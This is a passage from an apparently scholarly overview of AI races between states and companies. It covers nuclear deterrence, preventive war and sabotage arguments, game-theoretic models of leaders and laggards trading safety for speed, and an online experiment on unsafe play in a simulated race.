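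A one-sided advantage would be more dangerous. A state whose AI could find every intruder in its own networks while disabling the enemy's communications and sensors might win battles quickly with ordinary weapons. Fearon does not know whether this is realistic. Rendall and colleagues point out that a secret intrusion could also cause a war the victim would have avoided, because a government that does not know its rival has compromised its systems may stand firm in a crisis.

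A lag of a few months probably matters more in cyber operations than in tank warfare. An attacker can use a newly discovered software flaw the same day, whereas a better tank has to be manufactured first. Defenders can also move quickly, because the AI that finds a flaw can help repair it. Much therefore depends on who gets to use the AI first.

Governments without such a model would depend on the company that built it. If the company gave access only to selected customers, those customers could repair their systems before anyone else. Other countries would still benefit from repairs to software they also use, such as a common operating system, once they installed them. But those repairs would not fix programs that a country wrote for its own power grid or army. To check those programs, an excluded government might have to rely on an older or weaker model and hope that no attacker had a better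 one.

Some protection does not require AI. Fearon recommends backup communications and stricter use of "air gaps", which means keeping the most important computers physically disconnected from other networks. These measures are inconvenient, but a lagging state can afford them.

### Would the winner dominate everyone else?

Better drones and cyber tools help win battles, but rivals can copy or counter them. Some writers expect advanced AI to give a far greater advantage. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, meaning one large enough to allow complete world domination. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that the survival of the free world would be at stake in the race to AGI.

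The reasoning has three steps. First, a state that controls AGI can run a huge number of copies to do most kinds of work, including research. Second, its technology and economy then grow much faster than anyone else's. Third, the state uses this wealth and knowledge to build weapons that rivals cannot resist, perhaps including some that could destroy their nuclear forces or shoot down every missile.

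Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, question whether a narrow lead would be enough for this. They describe AI progress as a series of capability levels. A narrow victory would be decisive only if AI at some level could dominate a rival just one level below. They find it more plausible that the leader would need to be far ahead, for example at level 30 when everyone else is at level 15.

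Such a gap might be hard to open. Each improvement may cost more than the last, while rivals can catch up cheaply by training their own models on answers from the leader's model. They can also steal the leader's model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a framework with five levels of computer security, in which only the highest keeps out the best-resourced states. AI companies were generally thought to be at level two or three.

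The strongest reply is Aschenbrenner's point that AI could speed up AI research. Suppose the laggard is six months behind. If the leader's AI improves by one level a month, the laggard is six levels behind. If using AI to do the research raises that speed to ten levels a month, the same six months leave the laggard sixty levels behind. A lag that hardly matters today could then become decisive, unless the laggard reached the same acceleration in time or stole the results. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept this possibility and say a key uncertainty is whether such gains would soon run into diminishing returns.

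Even a state with a very large lead in software would have to turn it into hardware. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who doubt that any state could quickly turn AI into military dominance, because military strength depends largely on having enough of the important weapons. Fearon makes a similar point about organisations. Even a brilliant design for a drone swarm requires factories and trained soldiers, and officials who disagree about costs have to make thousands of small decisions before anyone can use it.

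### Nuclear weapons as insurance

Fearon's main argument is that nuclear weapons protect a laggard even if all these obstacles disappear. Before 1945, a state that fell far behind in wealth and weapons could expect a stronger one to conquer it. North Korea has a tiny economy and 7 per cent as many people as the United States, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite safe from invasion. An attacker with better tanks and drones could defeat its army and still lose several cities to nuclear retaliation.

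Before AI could give anyone world domination, it would have to remove the threat of nuclear retaliation, which it could do by helping to destroy all of an enemy's nuclear weapons in a surprise attack. Suppose the enemy has 100 missile launchers, and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one. If these chances are independent, the attacker has only a 37 per cent chance of destroying them all (0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.37). To be 95 per cent sure, it would need a success rate of 99.95 per cent against each launcher. The defender can make this harder by adding decoys and moving its launchers around at random. The attacker also can't rehearse the operation, so it has no good way of knowing its real chances.

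The chances would not be independent if a single cyberattack could disable the whole force. Fearon replies that states already keep their nuclear systems off other networks to a significant degree, and could isolate them further. An attacker who got in would probably disable the system only temporarily, and would still have to destroy the weapons.

Fearon thinks the other possibility, a perfect missile defence, is even less likely. The defender would need to stop every missile, including those that change course unpredictably. Bombs can also be delivered without missiles. A desperate state could smuggle one into the enemy's country, and Russia is developing a nuclear-powered torpedo, Poseidon, apparently in part because it fears American missile defences.

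Fearon admits that one can always imagine an AI that defeats any countermeasure, for example by controlling the minds of a country's leaders. But he thinks this would be a poor reason to race, because nobody could safely trust even their own government with such powers. Rendall and colleagues object that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. They compare people guessing whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear state to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Fearon's argument seems strong if AI resembles a very large staff of excellent engineers, but neither he nor his critics have any evidence about AI far beyond human understanding.

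States without nuclear weapons have more to fear. Fearon notes that drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, a disputed region held by ethnic Armenians. He adds that early use of better AI might help other states seize territory that nuclear powers would not risk a nuclear war to defend, and could help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. He guesses that AI will favour defenders on the whole, because attackers have to cross open ground, where better sensors and weapons can find and hit them. But a defender that is slow to adopt AI could lose before it benefits.

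Protecting a nuclear deterrent also reduces safety. Hidden bombs can go missing. Missiles programmed in advance to fly without further contact are immune to hacking, but nobody can recall them. A nuclear state that fell behind in AI could probably remain safe from conquest, but the measures it took might make an accidental war more likely.

### When a lead invites an attack

Winning the race could be dangerous even for the leader, because a state that expects to become much weaker has a reason to fight early. Fearon set out this logic in a 1995 article, and it applies even if neither side wants a war. Suppose two states dispute something worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. Today each has a 50 per cent chance of winning, so fighting now is worth 50 − 10 = 40 to each. Once one of them has better AI, its chance of winning will rise to 80 per cent. It could then get 80 − 10 = 70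 by fighting and will not settle for less, which leaves at most 30 for the other. The state falling behind therefore does better by fighting now. Its rival could promise today to leave it 40, but nothing would make the rival keep that promise after becoming stronger.

The result changes if war is more destructive. If each side would lose 20 by fighting, war now is worth only 30 to the weaker side, and its rival would later accept as little as 60, leaving up to 40 for the weaker side. Both could then prefer a settlement. Nuclear weapons make war far more destructive, so there is good reason to doubt that China or the United States would attack the other over a computing project. But a government that expects its rival to gain complete domination may think it has little to lose by attacking.

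It could also try sabotage, which costs less than war. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, argued that the threat of sabotage could prevent a race. They called the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear strategy of mutual assured destruction. A state that seemed close to dominating the others through AI could expect them to interfere with its project, first by cyberattack and if necessary by striking its data centres, so it would not try to dominate them.

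Critics have questioned whether the threat would work. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney titled their reply *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. Rendall and colleagues think it is unclear whether cyberattacks could stop a rival's programme, and find it hard to imagine a nuclear power bombing another's data centres over work that looks harmless. Rendall's two co-authors, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, had put more weight on the danger in 2025, when they argued that states should expect both sabotage and missile strikes in a race to AGI, and that a successful attack could halt work at a data centre almost at once.

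Sabotage also differs from nuclear retaliation in what each side can see. Everyone would notice the destruction of a city, and would usually know who did it. Karl Mueller, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, expects outsiders to have trouble measuring a rival's progress towards AGI. A state might therefore attack too early or miss its chance. He adds that the victim of a covert attack may not know whom to punish, which makes such attacks harder to deter. Governments that expected sabotage would also have more reason to hide their projects, which would make their progress even harder for rivals to measure.

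A laggard may also have reasons not to attack. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let American companies reach AGI first, then copy their work and put it to better use. In that case China would gain more from spying on American laboratories than from disabling them. Good security would protect the American lead, but would also make waiting and copying less attractive.

Rendall and colleagues nonetheless think a race would make war more likely. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction for now, which reduces the temptation to strike first, but clear signs that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself could change their minds. They cite the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, in which the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war to prevent a change in the balance of power. A crisis over Taiwan would be especially dangerous, since the island makes a large share of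 the world's advanced chips and its status is already disputed.

They also warn that states that are falling behind may hand more of their nuclear decisions to machines. A government that fears a sudden disarming attack has little time to decide whether to retaliate, and automation would save time. The Soviet Union built a partly automated system, known as the "dead hand", to make retaliation possible even if an attack killed its leaders. A lagging state that let AI make such decisions would lose the time in which a person could notice a false alarm.

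## Mathematical models of races between leaders and laggards

Whether fear of falling behind makes rivals careless is partly a question of logic. The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are too simple to answer it, because they leave out how far ahead the leader is, what each side knows about the other, and how much safety each gives up for speed. Researchers have built models that include some or all of these. The percentages below follow from numbers the modellers chose, and nobody has measured the most important of those numbers, so the percentages are not estimates of real risk.

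### Buying speed with safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents one of the first models of such races. Several teams, which could be companies or states, compete to build a very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. It then picks a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, so a safety level of 0.7 leaves a 30% chance of disaster.

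The weight µ sets how much capability counts in the race. When µ is large, differences in capability matter more than anything a team could gain by skimping on safety. The examples here have two teams and µ = 1, so the largest possible difference in capability gives as much advantage as abandoning all safety.

A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if its rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* is the team's enmity towards its rival. At enmity 0 the team does not care who wins safely, and at enmity 1 it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

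Suppose first that neither team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. Armstrong and his co-authors thought this was close to the truth in 2013, because nobody knew how hard AI was or which approach would work. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε. Winning gives it *s* and losing gives it *s*(1 − *e*), so each extra chance of winning is worth *se*. But in the half of cases in which it would have won anyway, it has now added ε to the risk of disaster, which costs it ε/2 on average. It stops cutting when the gain equals the cost:

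*se* = 1/2, so *s* = 1/(2*e*), up to a maximum of 1.

At enmity 1 both teams choose a safety level of 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50 per cent. At enmity 0.5 they choose total safety, and the risk is zero. More teams raise the risk, because each is less likely to win and so has less to lose by being reckless. With five teams and enmity 1, the risk is 80 per cent.

### What a lead buys

The calculation changes if both teams know both capabilities. Call the difference between them the lead, Δ, and suppose the leader has chosen safety *s*. To overtake it, the laggard would have to go below the leader's safety level by slightly more than Δ, so the laggard would win with a safety level of about *s* − Δ. That is also its payoff from overtaking. If it lets the leader win, it gets *s*(1 − *e*). It therefore leaves the leader alone as long as

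*s* − Δ ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can, so it picks the highest safety level that passes this test. That level equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the risk of disaster is 80 per cent. Halving enmity to 0.5 raises its safety to 0.4.

The formula is a precise version of Aschenbrenner's claim that a comfortable lead makes AI safer. It also shows the claim's limits, because the leader must skip any precaution that would let the laggard overtake it, and a given lead allows less safety when the rivalry is bitter.

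In a third version, each team knows its own capability but not its rival's. Each team sets its safety level at its capability divided by 1 + *e*. Strong teams are careful because they expect to win, while weak ones take more risks. The table gives the risk of disaster in all three versions.

| What the teams know | Risk at enmity 1 | Risk at enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
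| Their own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 42% |

The top row has the lowest risks, so ignorance is safest here. A team that does not know it is weak has no special reason to gamble, and two teams that do not know they are close have no special reason to undercut each other. According to the paper's abstract, danger rises whenever teams know more, but the right-hand column is an exception. At enmity 0.5, a lead of 0.5 is enough for total safety, and a leader that can see its rival knows when its lead is that large.

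If capability matters twice as much (µ = 2), the three risks at enmity 1 fall to 0, 33 and 42 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest steering research towards methods that offer little reward for recklessness. They also favour merging teams and setting up joint projects that reduce enmity.

### Laggards that gamble and laggards that give up

In the version with full information, the laggard only threatens to cut corners and never wins. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary working paper, models a race in which the laggard may carry out the threat. Two states learn about a risky military technology over many rounds. Knowledge has three levels, and in each round a state has a fixed chance of moving up one level. A state can wait, use the most powerful version it knows how to build, or use a weaker version it understands better. The powerful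 version is more likely to win the contest, but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. A state at the top level has mastered the technology and can use it without danger. Winning is worth 0, a disaster −1, and losing −*e*, where *e* is the enmity between the states and lies between 0 and 1.

A single round is enough to show when a laggard gambles. Suppose it will certainly lose if it waits. If it acts now, it wins with probability *w*, causes a disaster with probability *d*, and otherwise loses. Gambling is then better than waiting if

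*e* > *d*/(*w* + *d*).

A close laggard might have a 30 per cent chance of winning and a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster. It gambles if enmity is above 0.4. A distant laggard with the same chance of disaster, but only a 5 per cent chance of winning, gambles only if enmity is above 0.8.

Stafford and colleagues find the same pattern in their full model. They compare the states to runners near the end of a race. Runners who are level can win honestly, those far behind have given up, and those slightly behind can win only by cheating. If enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable, the danger to both states falls as the laggard catches up. If enmity is moderate or the laggard is far behind, the danger rises as it catches up. Holding a rival back could therefore raise or lower the danger, depending on how far back the rival is held and how much it minds losing. A leader that expects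 its rival to gamble recklessly also has a reason to use the technology early, before the rival can.

The inequality also explains why making a technology safer can increase the total risk. Take a laggard with enmity 0.35 and a 30 per cent chance of winning. If the chance of disaster is 20 per cent, it gambles only if its enmity is above 0.4, so it waits and causes no disasters. If engineers reduce the chance of disaster to 15 per cent, the threshold falls to 0.33. The laggard now gambles, and the risk of disaster it creates rises from zero to 15 per cent. This is risk compensation, in which people take more chances when they are better protected.

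In one of the paper's examples, with enmity 0.3, both states use their most powerful version at every stage if each attempt has less than about a 17 per cent chance of causing a disaster. Between 17 and 20 per cent, the laggard can hold back. Above 20 per cent, the leader can hold back too, and if the laggard catches up, both use the version they understand better. Cutting the chance of disaster from 21 to 16 per cent would therefore make both states more reckless. Past a certain point, further improvements do reduce the total risk. Bitter enemies reach that point sooner because they were going to take the risk anyway. Stafford and his co-authors always consider the least dangerous way for both sides to play, so rivals who failed to coordinate on it could do worse.

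### When a pause serves a state's own interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can each either race to superintelligence or pause. A state that wins by racing has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its superintelligence, while a state that wins after pausing faces no such risk. A state receives 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *W* if its rival wins safely, and −*C* if control is lost, where *W* is the winner's advantage and *C* is the harm from uncontrolled superintelligence. The outcome also depends on the capability gap between the states and on technological uncertainty, which determines how much a lead in capability improves a state's chance of winning.

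These numbers put the states in one of four "worlds":

- In Preemption, racing is the only stable outcome.
- In Trust, the states are in a stag hunt, so each pauses only if it expects the other to.
- In Safe Harmony, each pauses whatever the other does.
- In Subversion, the leader pauses because it fears disaster and will probably win anyway, while the laggard races to overtake it.

By the paper's formulas, two equally capable states with a winner's advantage of 1 and an uncertainty of 0.1 are in Preemption if *C* is below about 1.6, in Trust if it is between about 1.6 and 8.9, and in Safe Harmony if it is higher. A joint pause can therefore hold only if a disaster is more than one and a half times as bad as victory is good, and each state would pause alone only if it is almost nine times as bad. If uncertainty doubles, the thresholds drop to about 0.8 and 2.2, because racing then adds less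 to a state's chance of winning. If the winner's advantage falls to 0.7 instead, they drop to about 0.8 and 5.9.

Allowing *C* to be above 1 is mathematically less of a departure from the 2013 model than Roussel and colleagues suggest. A state loses *W* in a defeat and 1 + *C* in a disaster, so enmity in the 2013 sense is *W*/(1 + *C*). Equal states are in Preemption when their enmity is above roughly 0.39 and in Safe Harmony when it is below roughly 0.10. The all-or-nothing choice is new, and it creates the worlds between these two.

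A capability gap makes the leader willing to pause at a lower value of *C* than the laggard. If the leader would win 88 per cent of the time when both make the same choice, it pauses whatever the laggard does once *C* is above about 1.4. The laggard keeps racing until *C* reaches about 3.6, so the states are in Subversion between those values. Even a laggard with almost no hope of winning races until *C* is about 4.2, whereas a distant laggard in the model by Stafford and his co-authors usually gives up. The results differ because Roussel and his co-authors assume that only the winner can cause a disaster, so a hopeless attempt adds no risk for the laggard. In the other model, an attempt with little chance of winning can still end in disaster. Which assumption is better depends on whether an AI could do catastrophic damage before it was good enough to win the race.

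Policy depends on what leaders believe *C* to be. Roussel and his co-authors argue that the perceived cost is rising, and cite open letters by researchers, opinion polls, and the safety institutes that governments have founded since 2023. These suggest growing concern, but a government can worry about AI and still think defeat is worse. The 15 per cent figure is also a judgement, based loosely on surveys in which between 38 and 51 per cent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of extremely bad outcomes. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven co-authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence.

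### Restraint between companies that watch each other

Real competitors can respond to what a rival does, unlike players in a one-off choice. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change speed at any moment, from 0 (a complete stop) to 1 (full speed). Safety knowledge advances at its own steady speed *g*, which is below 1. There is no danger while the best AI stays within what safety knowledge can handle. Beyond that limit, a disaster could happen at any moment and would permanently end both companies' profits. A company's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β.

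Suppose both companies are exactly at the safety limit, and the rate of disaster beyond it is a constant λ. They can keep to the safe speed *g*, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, or race at full speed. If both race, their profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β) than if both pace. If λ is below this amount, both companies prefer racing, so pacing cannot last. A company that paces while its rival is certain to race gives up growth of (1 − *g*)α. If λ is above this second amount, the company is still better off pacing for a while, so permanent racing cannot last. If λ is between the two amounts, either pacing or racing can last, depending on what each company expects the other to do.

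With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, pacing becomes possible at a risk of 0.5 and racing breaks down at a risk of 1. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case between these two risk levels, in which one company starts with a small lead. If it slowed down until its rival, still racing, caught up, and then sped up again, it would earn about 1.5 per cent less than by racing throughout. So it races, although both companies would do better if both paced.

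In their pacing equilibrium, the leader gives up its lead by waiting near the safety limit while the laggard races to catch up. Both then continue at the safe speed. The leader will wait only if safety knowledge is not too far behind. Otherwise it would lose too much by waiting, so it never stops racing. Patient companies, greater danger and faster progress in safety all make pacing easier to sustain.

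Hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain. An AI company may use a new model internally long before releasing it, so its rivals see only its past progress. In an extension of the model, each company's progress becomes visible, profitable and dangerous only after a fixed lag. A company that secretly speeds up can build a lead throughout that lag, and it keeps the lead after its rival notices and starts racing too. With the numbers above and a constant risk of 0.9, pacing lasts only if the lag is shorter than about 0.61 units of time. With a risk of 0.6, the limit drops to about 0.09, so companies must be able to discover cheating faster when the technology seems less dangerous.

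This is compatible with the finding of Armstrong and his co-authors that ignorance is safest. Their teams choose only once, so they can use information only to work out how much safety they can keep or must give up. The companies in the newer model can also use it to punish a rival that breaks an understanding. So secrecy may reduce danger unless competitors have an understanding to protect, in which case secrecy may increase the danger.

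### What a race costs in months

Unlike the models above, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models calendar time. Three companies go through a takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company divides its computing power among serving customers, safety research and research on more capable AI. More capable systems are more dangerous, but safety knowledge builds up over time and reduces the danger at every later stage. Slower research on more capable AI therefore reduces the overall risk, unless the extra months of exposure to a dangerous system add more risk than the extra safety knowledge removes.

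| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two companies race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The top row is an input to the model. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation. Gan assumed the 50 per cent and then adjusted how much arriving early improves a company's chances until racing companies would choose that share. The other rows follow from these choices and from further assumptions about how research speeds up and how quickly safety knowledge grows.

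The racing and common-rule rows differ so much because a company and an industry judge a month's delay differently. Under a common rule nobody gains or loses ground, so a month's delay costs the industry only the usual discount on later income, which Gan sets at 0.25 per cent. The industry should accept the delay if it lowers cumulative hazard, the total danger over the whole period, by at least that much. A racing company counts only its own third of the danger its speed creates, so it needs a reduction three times as large, or 0.75 per cent, to make up for the discount. The delay also lowers its chance of winning the commercial prize, which raises the required reduction by another 7.5 percentage points. A racing company therefore rejects any delay that reduces the hazard by less than about 8.3 per cent a month, 33 times the industry's threshold.

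In the same model, if one company alone cuts its capability research to the level of the common rule, the other two reduce theirs from 50 to 35 per cent, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent. That is about 27 per cent of the reduction that the same limit would achieve if it applied to all three. Restraint by one company therefore helps in this model, but that company would gain by speeding up again, so a voluntary pledge would not last.

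Extra safety work alone still leaves a high risk of catastrophe. If every company raises its safety share from 5 to 25 per cent, the racing companies put all their remaining computing power into capability research, and the probability of catastrophe falls only to 54 per cent. Adding a common rule on speed would reduce it to 4 per cent. Risk compensation occurs here too, but it offsets only part of the improvement. Gan therefore expects that the White House Accord of September 2026, which provides for safety audits but does not regulate speed, will not slow the race.

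In the model, complete openness would work as well as a common rule. If every company published its discoveries about capability immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace they would keep under a common rule. Gan points out that real publications come late and leave things out, and that foreign rivals read them too.

The results are sensitive to the starting numbers. If the catastrophe probability at full speed is 25 per cent, a common rule lowers it to about 4 per cent, a reduction of 21 percentage points, compared with 69 in the main case. If the full-speed probability is below about 12 per cent, or the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, no reward for arriving early, however large, makes the companies choose the 50 per cent share that Gan started from. He also assumes that the danger ends when the takeoff period does, and leaves out what companies earn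 from customers along the way.

### How long an agreement between countries could last

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper, examines whether countries could do what the companies would not. Its model starts with a laggard six months behind the leader. At first, about 81 per cent of the laggard's progress comes from picking up the leader's discoveries. If the leader stops, the laggard has fewer discoveries left to pick up as the gap closes. It therefore takes 12 months to catch up, and the leader can pause alone for that long without falling behind.

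If the danger ends everywhere once the first country completes the takeoff, a year's pause by the leader, spent on safety research, would lower the global probability of catastrophe from 80 to 29 per cent, almost as much as a year's pause by both countries (27 per cent). If the laggard's project instead stays dangerous until it too is complete, the leader's pause leaves the probability at 94 per cent.

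A joint pause can last longer than a year if neither country secretly breaks it. In Gan's example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 from a joint pause, 3.2 from cheating successfully, and 1 from a race. If a country discovers its rival's cheating in time, a race follows. Cheating therefore stops being worthwhile once the chance of timely discovery reaches about 32 per cent, because 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1 is about 2.5.

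The longer the pause lasts, the harder it is to keep the chance of detection that high. Both countries keep adding chips, so a secret project that starts later moves faster. A laggard that cheated at the start of the pause would need 12 months to catch up. If it started after one year it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7. Inspectors would then have about half as long to find the project, so monitoring would have to be about twice as intensive. In the example, after month 18.9 monitoring costs more than either country gains from the agreement.

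Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the agreement to month 31.8, while doubling the cost would rule out an agreement from the start. If both countries also committed to the same safety research and let inspectors verify it, the agreement could last until month 25.5. Agreement is harder between close rivals. A laggard six months behind, with as much computing power as the leader but no help from the leader's discoveries, could catch up in 4.4 months, so no agreement would be possible at the assumed cost of monitoring.

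Restrictions that a leading country imposes only on itself can also backfire. A limit on monthly risk would make the leader's project safer, but Gan finds that it would raise the global probability of catastrophe from 80 to 97 per cent. The limit slows the leader mainly near the end, when its AI is most capable, which gives the unrestricted laggard time to reach the same dangerous level.

Gan chose the countries' payoffs and the cost of monitoring for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts of how long a treaty would last. He writes that no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and strategic control. The risks in the agreement game are also milder than those in his takeoff model. With the takeoff model's figures, an agreement was possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4 of the pause. Before month 6.1, a race would be so deadly that the leader would rather let the laggard cheat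 than resume racing. The laggard would know this, so the threat of a renewed race would not deter it from cheating.

### Which conclusions survive

The results of these models differ partly because of their assumptions about who can cause a disaster and whether players can respond to one another.

| Model | Players | What they choose | Who can cause a disaster | Can they respond to each other? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
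| Armstrong and colleagues | Two or more teams | Safety level | Only the winner | No |
| Stafford and colleagues | Two states | When to use a technology, and which version | Either state | Yes |
| Roussel and colleagues | Two states | Race or pause | Only the winner | No |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Two companies | Speed | Whichever is ahead | Yes |
| Gan, on companies | Usually three companies | Share of computing power for research | Any company | No |
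| Gan, on countries | Two countries | Pause or secretly advance | Either country | Once, after discovering cheating |

In every row of the table, going faster can make a disaster more likely. In the 2013 model, this is part of how teams score. The models therefore assume that competitors give up safety margin to go faster, so they cannot be evidence for that claim. They also assume that players calculate their interests correctly, which experiments with real people can test.

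In most of the models, enmity or a larger prize for winning increases the danger. Fudenberg and Koh's model is a partial exception. If the risk beyond the safety limit is constant and the companies can respond to each other, pacing is easier to sustain when a rival's progress does more damage to a company's profits, because a race between them becomes less attractive.

Risk compensation is a more consistent finding across the models. States in the model by Stafford and his co-authors use riskier versions of a technology when it improves. Companies in Gan's model speed up when safety research becomes more productive. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, lower risk makes racing more likely. The effect ranges from offsetting part of the benefit to increasing total danger. But Fudenberg and Koh also find that faster safety research encourages restraint, because it raises the speed at which companies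 can advance without danger.

The models give no general answer on whether a lead makes the world safer. A lead leaves room for precautions in the 2013 model and gives the leader time to pause in Gan's, but it can also provoke a laggard into gambling if the laggard is close enough behind. The models' results also differ on whether it is safer for rivals to know less about each other.

These models only partly support the claim that no side can slow down alone. The claim holds when the players think the danger is moderate compared with the prize. If they think the danger is great enough, a state in Safe Harmony pauses whatever its rival does, and a company in Fudenberg and Koh's model slows down even if its rival keeps racing. At lower levels of danger, a joint pause can hold if each side expects the other to keep to it. At the lowest levels, both would rather race.

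## Experiments and simulation games on racing

Real people may be more afraid of losing, or more cautious, than the players in the mathematical models. To find out, researchers have watched people compete in experiments with cash prizes, in professional sport and in role-playing games about AI.

### An AI race played for money

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired up strangers online and asked them to act as rival companies developing a technology. Before collecting data, they registered two hypotheses, that people would play more safely when unsafe development was more dangerous to them and that a person's taste for gambling would affect how unsafely that person played. The data supported neither hypothesis. Their other findings come from exploratory analyses, which they turned to after seeing these results.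 Searching data for patterns will turn up some by chance, so other researchers need to replicate the findings before anyone relies on them.

In each round, both players chose at the same time between a safe move, which advanced them 1 step, and an unsafe move, which advanced them 1.5. Moves also earned points. A safe move earned 1 point against a safe rival and 0.6 against an unsafe one, while an unsafe move earned 2.4 against a safe rival and 2 against an unsafe one. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so the average race had nine rounds. The player with more steps at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize.

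A winner who had made unsafe moves could lose all the points from the race. The chance of this "setback" was the share of the player's moves that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. A winner in the 60 per cent group who had played unsafe half the time therefore had a 30 per cent chance of a setback. The same risk applied to players who tied, but not to losers.

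The table shows what a player could expect to earn, in points, if both players always made the same kind of move.

| Player and rival | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both always unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Player unsafe, rival safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Player safe, rival unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At a maximum risk of 10 per cent, unsafe play is best whatever the rival does, and two unsafe players earn slightly more than two safe ones. At 60 and 90 per cent, the four combinations of safe and unsafe play form a stag hunt, because a player does best by doing the same as the rival. But players can also make just one unsafe move, which makes a rival who always plays safe easy to beat. That single move wins the race by half a step. In a nine-round race at a maximum risk of 60 per cent, it carries a risk of less than 7 per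 cent and raises expected earnings from 59 to about 103.

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people, and 340 finished. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions that 338 participants made from the second round onwards. Participants chose the unsafe option 56 per cent of the time at both 60 and 90 per cent risk. At 90 per cent risk, a winner who chose it that often would have lost everything about half the time.

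At 10 per cent risk, the share of unsafe moves was higher, at 64 per cent. This suggests that danger mattered somewhat, but Fernández Domingos and Han added this group after seeing how people had played in the others. The group also had a larger share of South Africans, at 69 per cent compared with 23 and 43 per cent in the other two. Once the analysis allowed for nationality and other characteristics, the differences between the groups were no longer statistically significant.

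### Replying to a rival and falling behind

The clearest exploratory finding is that players tended to answer an unsafe move with one of their own. In the fullest version of the analysis, if a player's own last move had been safe, a rival's unsafe move multiplied the odds of an unsafe reply by about 1.8. This would raise a 50 per cent chance of an unsafe move to nearly 65 per cent.

The size of this effect depends on the statistical method. Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance a type of model that allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout the race. In that model, the odds rise by a factor of only about 1.3, with a p-value of 0.057. This means that if there were no real effect, a pattern at least this strong would appear by chance 5.7% of the time, slightly above the usual 5% threshold. Part of the larger estimate may therefore come from pairs in which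 both players were unsafe from the start, rather than from one player reacting to the other.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. If both players had just moved safely, being a step ahead lowered the odds of an unsafe move by about a quarter. Of the two full versions of the analysis, this result was significant only in the one that accounted for each player's first move (p = 0.048, compared with 0.113 in the other). If the player's own last move had been unsafe, the coefficients add up to about a fifth higher odds of an unsafe move for a player a step ahead. In simpler versions, which assume that a lead has the same effect whatever the players did last, a lead also went with slightly more unsafe play, though not significantly.

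The confusion arises partly because a player could get ahead only by making more unsafe moves than the rival. The players in the lead were therefore often those who had been reckless all along, so it is hard to separate the effect of their position from that of their habits. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that their results do not show what a move in one round causes in the next.

The rules also gave losing players a reason besides fear to be unsafe. A player who was sure to lose could not suffer a setback, and an unsafe move still earned more points than a safe one. Armstrong and his co-authors had likewise predicted that weak teams would take more risks. But a state that fell behind in AI could not count on being protected from setbacks, as losers were in this game.

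### What the players can tell us about states

The experiment cannot show that competition makes people less careful, because it had no comparison group of people who developed the same technology without a rival. The players were also individuals competing for a £2 prize in a session of about 20 minutes, whereas a government has advisers who can object and would lose far more in a disaster.

The player risked only their own money, whereas an AI accident could harm the rival and people outside the race. It is hard to say which way this biases the result. People may take more risks when others bear part of the harm, but they may also be more reluctant to hurt others than to lose a few pounds.

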